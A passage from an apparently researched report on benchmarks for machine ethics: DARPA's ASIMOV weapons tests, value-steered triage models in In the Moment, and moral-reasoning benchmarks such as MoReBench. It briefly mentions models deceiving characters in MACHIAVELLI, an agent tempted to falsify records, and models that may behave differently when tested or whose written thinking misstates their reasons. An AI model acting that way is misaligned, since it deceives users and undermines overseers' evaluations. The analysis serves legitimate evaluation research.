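The team broke the five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. A language model turns a written description of a scene into settings for a simulator, and another program varies the settings to produce many versions of the scene. Each observable has a table of conditions that make it harder to achieve. For recognising vehicles, the conditions are the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, each rated from 10 to 100.

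The difficulty of a run is the lowest of these ratings. This rule is meant to stop a system from earning more credit than it deserves. But according to the table, a flight at 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours from solar noon, has a difficulty of only 10 if it isn't raining. If the drone fails at difficulty 10, a reader can't tell whether it performed badly or had no chance of seeing anything.

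The conditions in this table also have little to do with ethics. DARPA had written that it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical problems, not how well they detect objects. Detection does matter morally, since a drone that can't tell a bus from a missile launcher can't protect the people on the bus. Diller and colleagues also varied how many civilians were present and how close they were. But fog does not create a conflict between two duties. A benchmark that treats fog as an ethical difficulty has doubtful construct validity, for the same reason as a bias test that mostly measures reasoning.

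The scoring is also odd. Diller and colleagues give an example with three observables, whose difficulties are 30, 80 and 50. A run's score is the lowest difficulty among the observables the drone achieved, and the confidence is the share of observables it achieved.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved | 30 | 100% |
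| Run 2 | Failed | Achieved | Achieved | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

In the second run, the drone failed the easiest task and its score rose from 30 to 50. A drone that achieved everything in both runs would average only 30, less than the drone that failed once, so an official who compared the two by score alone would choose the worse one. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, and the fall in confidence does reveal the failure.

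Their general formula does not guarantee that the confidence will fall, because it counts how many of an attribute's immediate branches have a score. In this example, the first two observables feed one behaviour and the third feeds another. Both behaviours therefore still have a score after the failure, and the formula, read literally, gives a confidence of 100% for the second run. The example avoids this by counting the three observables instead.

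For the experiment, the team ran 215 configurations across 12 levels of difficulty and reported on five attributes. The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemy forces and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

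This result is useful, and measuring the drone's skill at its mission would not have revealed it. But it was easy to predict. The team's listed conditions for engaging a target are a confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels across frames. None of these concerns bystanders, so anyone who read the list could have guessed that the drone would ignore bystanders. The experiment shows that the benchmark can catch an obvious flaw in one simple system, but how well it can find subtle flaws is still unknown.

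The failure was also visible because the team reported the five attributes separately. An average would have combined the one bad result with four good ones. DARPA wanted contractors to combine their measurements into a small set of scores, one for each principle, and any such combination can hide a failure like this one.

Diller and colleagues mention other limits. Breaking down the principles takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the military task. A simulation also can't show whether a physical kill switch works, although the ability to switch a system off is one of the most concrete demands in the five principles.

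Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on another part of the problem, finding the scenarios most worth testing. Saab names Devesh Upadhyay and Chuchu Fan among the leaders of their joint ASIMOV team, and both co-wrote *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper that DARPA funded. *SEED-SET* starts from the fact that nobody has a list of correct ethical scores. It uses one statistical model to predict the measurable results of a scenario, such as cost, and a second to learn which results a stakeholder prefers.

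Asking people to compare thousands of results would be slow and expensive, so a language model, GPT-4o, takes the stakeholder's place. It receives a written statement of priorities and two sets of results, and picks the better set. The system then chooses new scenarios to simulate, favouring those that would be most informative or that best fit the priorities.

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on power grids, a firefighting drone and traffic routing, but not on weapons. It found up to twice as many of the best-fitting scenarios as rival methods. In the power-grid test, the language model had to put service to neglected areas first and cost second, and ignore everything else, including how evenly the grid distributed voltage. When the researchers switched to a stakeholder who cared mainly about cost, the preferred scenarios changed to match.

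The researchers measured success mainly with a formula they wrote to match their instructions to the language model. For the power grid, this formula was the score for neglected areas minus half the cost. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method searches efficiently once someone has supplied a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right, and Parashar and colleagues expressly take no position on that. According to MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, they would also need a user study to find out whether the scenarios improve real decisions.

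Arizona State University is a partner in UNSW's project, "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, the UNSW researchers Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) study how to combine several ethical measures into one number. They assume somebody has already found acceptable measures, and ask how much weight each should receive. The paper does not mention ASIMOV, but the US Department of Defense partly funded the work through the university.

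Their example compares two scenarios in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of engaging, and 4 for proportionality, where a higher score means that the weapon is more likely to be permitted to engage. The second scores 8 and 10. If *w* is the weight for force protection and the rest goes to proportionality, the totals are:

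- First scenario: 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*)
- Second scenario: 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

The first scenario ranks higher whenever *w* is greater than 6/13, or about 0.46. Akay and colleagues calculated the weight in three ways and got 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07. Using the weapon in the first scenario therefore ranks higher under the first two methods, and using it in the second scenario ranks higher under the third. The scores were the same each time, so the choice of statistical method determined the ranking.

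All three methods weight a measure by how much it varies in the simulations. The third also uses an expert's expectations, and gives more weight to a measure whose variation departs further from them. Akay and colleagues reason that a measure that hardly varies does little to help a commander choose between options, so even casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for ranking the options, but not for deciding whether any of them is acceptable. A weapon that kills many civilians wherever it is used is worse than one that does so only in towns, yet by this reasoning its casualties would count for less.

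Akay and colleagues leave the final choice to a human commander, but they also suggest that an autonomous system could use the same method to set its own weights and decide whether to fire. ASIMOV does not fund weapon algorithms, but developers can still build a method meant for testing weapons into the weapons themselves.

CoVar's benchmark, GEARS, represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of things and the relations between them. CoVar's technology chief, Pete Torrione, described this as "a new mathematics of ethics" in an announcement by Duality AI, which supplies the simulator. The announcement gives no test results. Little is public about the work of Lockheed Martin, RTX or Systems & Technology Research.

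As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results for coverage, repeatability or compactness, or said whether it went ahead with the second phase. Its website still describes the programme's benchmarks in the future tense. If both phases went ahead on schedule, the contracts from late 2024 should be ending about now. When DARPA awarded them, it promised that the work would be public and the eventual tools open to the world, but under the earlier solicitation, contractors would probably need DARPA's permission to publish. Some papers have come out, but outsiders do not appear to have a finished ASIMOV benchmark to run.

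### The dispute over quantifying military ethics

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that people have debated the ethics of machines since 1942 without producing measurements that others can check. Testers need measurable, independently verifiable criteria and a shared language for reporting results. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads UNSW's project, says in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that international discussion of autonomous weapons has stayed general, while a test could evaluate the particular system an army wants to use.

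Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that ethics can be measured in this way. Ethics "isn't quantitative", he told The New Republic. People develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them, whereas an AI system can practise a task billions of times. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told the magazine that for her team doubt is "really more like probability", and that a system that detected it could have acted differently might then evaluate whether it should have.

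Asaro is probably right that a benchmark can't measure moral character, but a test of conduct doesn't have to. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians whether or not the attacker has a conscience, and a tester can count how often a drone marks a target near civilians. Some rules are harder to quantify. Proportionality, for example, requires comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Akay and colleagues accept that some principles may have no satisfactory measure and would leave those to the commander.

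A more serious difficulty is that numbers can hide moral choices. Someone decides that 50 metres is far enough, that neglected areas matter more than cost, or that force protection deserves a weight of 0.54. These decisions are unavoidable, and writing them down lets others object to them. An official who sees only "Responsible, level 5" cannot do so. DARPA's demand for independent verification is therefore met only if outsiders can examine the weights, thresholds and supposedly correct answers as well as the final scores.

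Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, gave a narrower defence of the research. She told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, and that she was not saying DARPA believes it can. This is a good reason to run an experiment, provided that DARPA reports a failure as openly as a success, but it has not yet publicly reported either.

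Another worry is that a score could help to justify weapons that an army should not have. DARPA wrote that quantitative standards would be critical to "wider acceptance of autonomy". A philosopher from one of the rejected teams compared the contract for RTX, formerly Raytheon, to a satirical headline, because the company that makes the weapons would help to work out their ethics. The magazine asked Asaro whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, and he replied that they do so anyway.

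The sums involved would make a favourable score very valuable to a manufacturer. Under the administration's proposal, the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare would receive $54 billion in 2027, up from $226 million in 2026, according to Defense One (2026). The 2027 figure is about 2,000 times what DARPA requested for ASIMOV over its first two years.

On the other hand, the Pentagon is already buying autonomous weapons and would be unlikely to stop if nobody measured their behaviour. Tests can also produce unwelcome results: Diller and colleagues advised against using their drone near civilians. But such advice is not binding. Directive 3000.09 does not require a weapon to reach any Autonomy Readiness Level, and a commander could send a drone with a poor record into a town without breaking any rule about scores. A benchmark can restrain the use of weapons only if a bad result has consequences,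 and ASIMOV was not set up to impose any.

Elke Schwarz raises a different objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Being responsible means answering to other people, including those affected by an attack, and Schwarz argues that this remains a relation between humans. Efforts to build "responsible AI" concentrate on legal compliance, but lawful conduct is not always ethical. These efforts could therefore strip the idea of ethics of its meaning while appearing to support it.

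The first of the five principles supports part of this argument, because it makes people responsible for the AI that they develop and use. A high score for "responsible" means at most that the drone behaved with care in the tested scenarios, not that it can be held accountable for deaths. The label is confusing. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who also applied for an ASIMOV contract, fears how soldiers will interpret such systems and expects them to say that they killed a man "because the computer told me to".

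A published score could make that excuse harder to use. If a commander had read that a drone often marks targets beside bystanders and sent it into a market anyway, the report would be evidence against him. Diller and colleagues want measurements partly to hold people accountable for misusing a system. But a high score could have the opposite effect, because a commander whose drone killed civilians could point to the score and say the testers had approved the drone.

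## How can a system be tested when experts disagree about the right choice?

Most tests, including ASIMOV's, need an answer key. For example, doctors have to agree on which patients have fractures before researchers can score a program that looks for them on X-rays. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions without an answer key, where trusted people disagree and no right answer exists. Uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make these decisions harder. The main example is battlefield triage, deciding which wounded people to treat first.

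Suppose a medic reaches two men with similar gunshot wounds, one of whom started the shooting. Some medics would treat the victim first, and others would start with whoever was nearer. An ordinary test can't mark either choice right or wrong until somebody settles the moral question. In the Moment leaves that question open and instead measures decision-maker alignment, or how closely a system's choices resemble those of a particular person or group. Researchers then ask medics whether they would hand decisions over to a system whose choices resemble their own.

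DARPA took the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts drew. If the program stays within that range over many trials, they call it comparable to a human.

The analogy is weaker for values. Experts' outlines of an organ probably scatter around its real edge, but medics' priorities may not scatter around the right ones. If most medics favour their own unit, a system that does the same will look normal. The programme's later experiments also compare systems with individual medics, so a system that matches one extreme medic gets a high score. Comparing it with a range of experts would at least expose a system more extreme than any of them.

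### Measuring a medic's priorities

The programme describes each medic by a few attributes, which are tendencies that affect difficult choices. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

| Attribute | What it measures | A dilemma that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the attacker or the victim first? |
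| Affiliation focus | How far someone ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own military unit | Treat a soldier from your unit or a stranger with comparable injuries? |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first during dangerous triage | Run to a patient under fire or wait for the shooting to stop? |
| Search or stay | How far someone looks for more patients instead of treating the current ones | Finish a bandage or check the next building? |

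A single answer reveals little, because a medic who treats the victim first may just think his wounds are worse. Researchers therefore need many dilemmas. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per scenario. That was too many for their experiments, so they used about 12 for each attribute, and later six. To compensate for having fewer answers, they used a statistical method that replaces each answer with a small smooth hump and adds the humps together. The resulting curve shows a medic's usual tendency and how much it varies.

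To compare a medic with a system, Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two distributions and measures how far each one lies from that average. If *P* is the medic's distribution, *Q* the system's and *M* their average, the formula is:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P*, *M*) + ½ D(*Q*, *M*)

Here D(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) over all possible choices. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two choices and that a medic treats the victim first in 80% of dilemmas. The divergence is smaller when a system matches the medic more closely. It is 0 for a system that treats the victim first in 80% of dilemmas, about 0.03 for 60%, and about 0.28 for 20%.

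Because the formula compares overall patterns, a system could match the 80% perfectly but treat the attacker first in different dilemmas from the medic.

The method also requires people to agree on which attribute each choice expresses. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built a triage dataset for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, in which the person who wrote each scenario labelled the options and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. People can more easily agree that treating the victim first shows a concern with merit than that it is right, but a wrong label would still distort every score that depends on it.

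### Steering a language model to a profile

Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the programme's decision-making algorithms, while another company, CACI, runs the evaluation, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). This gives the tests some independence from the developers, though two Kitware researchers are named on CACI's presentation of the results.

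In their first method, Hu and colleagues instructed a language model to value an attribute, such as fairness, highly and sampled five answers. They then sampled five more under the opposite instruction and counted each of those as a vote against the option it chose. They measured accuracy as how often the model chose the option whose label matched the instruction. On 62 triage scenarios, the method raised the best model's accuracy from about 50% to 83% when the instruction set an attribute high and 86% when it set one low.

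Kitware's later method gives the final choice to a formula. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, call it few-shot comparative regression, and it works in four steps:

1. For each attribute, the researchers give the model a definition, a scoring scale, the scenario with all its possible responses, and five similar scenarios with scores already attached.
2. The model writes a short reason and then a score between 0 and 1 for each response. It scores the responses side by side, which is why the method is "comparative".
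3. In the more accurate version, the model repeats this five times and the program averages the scores.
4. The program picks the response whose scores are closest to the target profile.

Closeness is measured by the straight-line distance between a response's scores (*s*₁, *s*₂, …) and the target values (*t*₁, *t*₂, …), which is √[(*s*₁ − *t*₁)² + (*s*₂ − *t*₂)² + …].

Suppose the attacker belongs to the medic's own unit and the victim does not, so merit and affiliation conflict. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.6, while Medic B's values are 0.3 and 0.7, respectively.

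| Response | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the attacker first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.76 | **0.28** |
| Treat the victim first | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.51** | 0.85 |

The system treats the victim first on behalf of medic A and the attacker first on behalf of medic B. Only the target changes between medics, so the language model scores the responses just once. Developers can inspect the scores, and the model's own leanings affect the choice less. When Adams and colleagues had a model choose directly, it did poorly at following profiles with low moral scores, but the distance formula handled high and low profiles about equally well.

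However, the formula weights every attribute equally, and this example includes no measure of how badly anyone is hurt. The distances would be the same whether the victim was bleeding to death or had a sprained wrist. A developer would have to add medical urgency as another attribute or as a separate rule.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers, not on triage. One dataset had two answers to each question, so guessing would score 50%. The method scored 59% with a small model and 68% with a much larger one. On a second dataset, of moral questions, the larger model raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 58.9%. These models are old, so current ones may do better.

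McVay and colleagues report that steered triage systems matched their targets significantly better than unsteered ones on all four attributes, and on profiles from real participants that combined all four. Steering therefore works at least well enough to test whether medics care about it.

### Did medics trust systems that resembled them?

In the first formal experiment, Cohn and colleagues studied 32 people, including military medics, doctors and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. The team then made the scenarios clearer and retested the same two attributes. This time, alignment predicted trust for the priority placed on saving the most lives, but not for the priority placed on patients' later quality of life. When the team rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both.

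The new scoring method may well be better, but researchers who revise a measure after a disappointing result have more chances to get a good result. The new method therefore needed testing on new people.

McVay and colleagues tested different attributes in a newer study. They recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and analysed results for 64. Each participant answered dilemmas, and the researchers selected the profiles most and least like that person's. Participants then saw decisions from an aligned system, a misaligned system and an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each one.

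Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of *r* = .22 when the systems differed on one attribute and .23 when they differed on several. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The rest reflects such things as how generous each participant was with ratings, other features of the decisions, and chance. The experiment deliberately used the closest and most distant profiles, which usually produces a stronger correlation than a random mix of systems would.

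Alignment had a clearer effect on delegation. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either system, this would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50% to 73%. McVay and colleagues don't say how large a unit is, so it is hard to tell how much more similar a system would need to be to have this effect.

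When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a correlation of only .23, because a choice between two systems removes differences in how people use a rating scale and counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

But a forced choice can't show whether a medic would want either system to take over. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose among three AI advisors for everyday problems, or choose none. The advisors matched a participant's values in their recommendations, their reasons or both. Participants chose no advisor 12% of the time when the task was to consult one, and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. The participants were civilians, but a forced choice would have missed these refusals.

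Kitware has described the programme's delegation goal in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes it as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. The triage experiment reached the first goal but did not measure the second, because a person can prefer one system to another without letting it make 85% of their decisions.

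Cohn and colleagues also did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human or AI. British researchers did the same when they tried the programme's methods at two military bases in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. They revealed the AI only after the exercise and have not announced results. Hiding the AI helps to isolate the effect of similar choices on trust, but a medic in the field would know she was delegating to an AI and might trust it less.

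A study from outside the military offers some support. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage problems to 263 people with no medical training. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when it made the same choice they had, with correlations of .15 and .22 in two groups.

Smith and colleagues also concluded that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision, but their figures do not support this. Trust was somewhat lower without an explanation, though this could have been chance (*p* = .10). Contrary to the conclusion, the estimated drop was larger when participants disagreed with the decision, but that difference could also easily have been chance.

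### Virtual reality and cyber defence

A medic's answer to a written dilemma may not match what she would do among wounded people. McVay and colleagues therefore compared participants' measured attributes with their behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move freely. The attributes predicted the order in which participants treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients' priority, and how they responded to nearby patients and to threats. The presentation gives no effect sizes. The result supports this way of measuring human priorities, but the study did not test whether a steered system would make good decisions in the same emergency.

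DARPA originally planned to follow small-unit triage with mass-casualty events. According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence, where an AI might have to weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability against one another. For example, if an attacker breaks into a hospital's network, disconnecting it could protect patients' records but leave doctors without test results. Kitware says this phase is meant to let people delegate decisions to an AI without supervising each one.

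The second phase was due to last 18 months, until around October 2026. As of early December, DARPA does not appear to have published results on delegation in cyber defence. DARPA now describes the programme as research on aligning "super intelligence" with individuals, although the triage experiments used ordinary language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Trust and ethical correctness

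The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, according to *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* by its first manager, Turek (2024). An experiment can measure this willingness, but it doesn't show that the person ought to delegate. A medic who puts foreign patients last might gladly delegate to a system that does the same. The alignment score and the trust rating would then both be high, even though the system treated those patients badly.

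DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) sets a higher aim: AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The delegation experiments test only whether people are willing. To show that the trust isn't foolish, researchers would also need to know how often the system misjudges an injury and how many patients would survive, since a system could share a medic's priorities exactly and still miss internal bleeding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an AI's values together with its accuracy and the actions available to it.

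Some disagreements between experts are also partly about facts, which have right answers. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) divides a triage decision into the probability *p* that a patient needs emergency care and a cost ratio *c*, which is how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. A doctor who minimises expected cost refers the patient when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*).

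Suppose two doctors both estimate a 30% chance that a patient has an emergency. One considers a missed emergency nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so her threshold is 10% and she refers the patient. The other considers the two errors equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he doesn't. Testers can check the 30% estimate against what happens to similar patients. They can't check how the doctors weigh the two errors this way, but they can at least require someone to state and defend the weighting.

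### What the First Geneva Convention requires

The law also answers some of the moral questions that the programme leaves open. Article 12 of *Geneva Convention (I)*, the 1949 treaty that protects wounded and sick soldiers, allows "only urgent medical reasons" to justify priority in the order of treatment. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria.

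The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes the laws of war, states that medical reasons, not nationality, justify treating one patient before another. Merit and affiliation are not medical reasons, so a medic may not make a badly wounded enemy wait while she treats a lightly wounded friend, even if the enemy started the fight.

The programme's researchers could reply that their dilemmas concern patients with comparable injuries, as in Dstl's example of affiliation focus. A medic can't use medical urgency to choose between two equally urgent patients, but she has to treat one first. On a lenient reading of Article 12, she may then use another criterion. But always favouring her own side looks very much like an adverse distinction, because the enemy patient would wait every time. Starting with the nearest patient would avoid this problem.

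Steering can also affect cases that are not ties. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates this with triage scenarios that use the same attributes as those of Hu and colleagues. In one scenario, a thief and a person who had tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unsteered model treats the thief first for that reason. When its instructions favour moral desert, an attribute close to merit focus, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". The steering succeeded as a demonstration of alignment, but if both patients were wounded soldiers, the steered choice would violate Article 12, while the unsteered one would comply with it.

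Hu and colleagues treat fairness as an adjustable attribute, which their method can set to low. They define fairness as valuing nobody more because of group membership, identity or prior actions, which is close to what Article 12 requires. Experts may well differ in how fair they are, but this doesn't show that every level of fairness is equally acceptable.

"Personal safety" and "search or stay" fit the programme's premise better. Article 12 forbids wilfully leaving the wounded without care, but does not specify how much gunfire a medic must face or when she should leave one patient to look for others. Two conscientious medics could disagree about these choices without either breaking the law.

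An army can measure a tendency without approving of it. It could use the merit and affiliation scores to find systems, or medics, that favour the wrong patients and correct them. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify a medic's biases, for instance against patients with severe disabilities, and say that personalisation must stay within doctrinal or ethical limits. Developers using Kitware's method could apply such limits by ranking patients by medical urgency first and consulting the medic's profile only where the law allows discretion. McVay and colleagues do not report a test of such a limit.

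### The case for aligning with individuals

Within such limits, there is a strong case for aligning a system with a particular medic. Smith and colleagues recount that one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting. In such an emergency, a committee cannot discuss each patient. If a machine makes some of the decisions, it will apply somebody's priorities. A standard system's priorities come from its supplier, or from training on the average preferences of people who may never have treated a casualty.

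A trained medic is a better source for the choices that law and medicine leave open. She knows the situation, she is accountable, and she could lawfully have made the same choice herself. If the system shares her priorities, she can also predict what it will do and decide when to hand over to it. Armies already accept that two good medics will sometimes choose differently. That variety provides some safety, because a flaw in one standard set of priorities would affect patients everywhere.

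This argument is persuasive for a choice such as whether to search or stay, but it depends on the medic knowing what she has delegated. She can't take responsibility for a profile she has never seen, or predict a system she believes is another medic. Patients also have no say in whose profile the system uses. They have no say in which human treats them either, but a human can change her mind at the bedside, while software could use her answers to a few written dilemmas to make decisions about hundreds of people she never meets.

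## What do tests of values in language models measure?

Most of the systems that In the Moment steered towards a medic's priorities were ordinary language models, which have leanings before anyone steers them. Researchers and developers have built many tests of these leanings. Some test a model's moral judgement, and others test whether it treats opposing political views evenly.

Suppose an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the rules on reporting. The dilemma comes from *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. A tester could score three different things:

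| What the test scores | In the medicine case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Does the model say that the agent should report truthfully? | The model may give the right answer for a bad reason |
| The reasons | Does it consider the other patients and the effects of false records, and weigh them? | It may reason well on paper and then act differently |
| Conduct | With access to the records, does it falsify them? | It may have left them alone by luck, or because it failed to see the opportunity |

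### From answers to reasons

Early benchmarks mostly scored models' answers. ETHICS (2020) compared models' judgements with widely shared moral judgements, and Delphi (2021) was a model trained to give moral verdicts on everyday situations. MACHIAVELLI (2023) came closer to testing conduct. Models played text-based adventure games in which they could get ahead by deceiving or harming other characters.

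Researchers still mainly score models' answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most evaluations test whether a model can match human judgements. This works poorly for dilemmas, where thoughtful people disagree. A short written case also makes the model's task easier, because it states that a false report is at issue. An agent handling thousands of records would have to notice the false report by itself.

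According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the dominant approach to testing values in language models adapts psychological questionnaires designed to assess people's morality. Psychologists can check such a questionnaire against how people behave outside the test, but its validity for people does not establish its validity for a language model, which may have been trained on the questionnaire and articles about it. The overview also notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently, so their results lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

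*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that advises the research agent to report truthfully performs well. It is competent only if it gives that advice because false records would harm patients and the research, and not, for example, because the question contained the word "rules".

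The distinction matters because nobody can test every case in advance. A hospital that wanted a model to help allocate organ transplants could try it on a thousand past patients, but the next patient might differ from all of them. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works.

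Competence is hard to demonstrate, partly because of how language models are built and partly because morality is complicated. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, both moral and non-moral, that change with the context. People around the world also disagree about morality, so a model used globally needs a standard that allows for this. The researchers recommend combining adversarial tests with confirmatory ones. In the medicine case, an adversarial tester might change details that shouldn't matter, such as the children's names, and see whether the advice changes. A confirmatory tester might change something that should matter, such as how ill the other patients are, and check that the model takes it into account.

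The roadmap proposes research rather than reporting results. Even if that research were done, conduct would still need to be tested separately, because a person can understand why lying is wrong and still lie.

### How MoReBench grades moral reasoning

MoReBench puts part of this programme into practice by grading a model's reasons without requiring a particular conclusion. It has 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the marking schemes. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. The expert who writes a scheme gives each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful), and a second expert reviews the scheme.

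For the medicine case, part of a scheme might look like this (the criteria are invented):

| Criterion | Weight | Did the model do this? | Criterion satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that other patients need the medicine | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how false reports could damage the research | +2 | No | No |
| Suggests an honest way to ask for priority | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends falsifying the records | −3 | No | Yes |

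The model satisfies criteria worth 8 of the 10 available points, so it would score 80%. The benchmark's text describes a scale from 0 to 100, but its published formula produces values from −1 to 1. Read literally, the formula would also reward the model for recommending the falsification, because it turns negative weights into positive ones. The results for each aspect of reasoning avoid this problem because they give the share of criteria that a model satisfied.

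The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on 500 of the cases. They mainly graded the "thinking" that a model writes before its final answer, and used another language model as the judge.

| Aspect of reasoning | What the criteria look for | Average satisfied | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | All the relevant moral considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
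| Logical process | Weighing the considerations against one another | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | Practical courses of action and their implications | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations against each other, which the researchers attribute to developers' emphasis on preventing harm. But the comparison is not quite fair, because omitting something is easier than explaining it, and even a blank response would satisfy every criterion with a negative weight.

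The marking schemes have better evidence of construct validity than most value tests do. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion, and other experts wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily have been chance. So on average the schemes don't seem to reward one side of a dilemma, although with 30 cases some individual schemes might. Experts also deliberately wrote worse arguments, and these scored significantly differently from the good ones.

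Other results cast doubt on what the score measures. In several families of models, the smallest model scored highest. The researchers suspect that small models spell out more steps, giving the judge more to credit, while larger ones do more of the reasoning without writing it down. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The ranking therefore depends on whether a tester values thoroughness or brevity. For models whose developers hide the full thinking, the judge often saw only a generated summary, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

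MoReBench scores had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). This is encouraging, since accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ seems largely to track reasoning ability. But the researchers compared only 14 models, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

A smaller set of 150 cases tests whether a model can reason within a particular moral theory when told to. The models averaged 65.9% for Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness. They scored 58.0% for Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% for contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. A developer who steers a model towards one of these theories may therefore get worse reasoning than if they had chosen another. The scores don't show which theory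 a model ought to follow.

The experts' backgrounds also limit the benchmark, because about 83% of them came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Philosophers elsewhere might agree with most of the criteria, but Haas and colleagues have good reason to want a broader standard for models used worldwide.

In about 41% of the cases, the model plays an AI agent that has to make the decision, but it only writes about what to do and doesn't change any records. Even the link between a model's thinking and its final answer is uncertain. Models with better thinking tended to give better final answers after the adjustment for length (*r* = .47, *p* = .08), but the correlation was only .21 without it. Written thinking may also fail to reflect what produced the answer, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

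### The American "unbiased AI" principles

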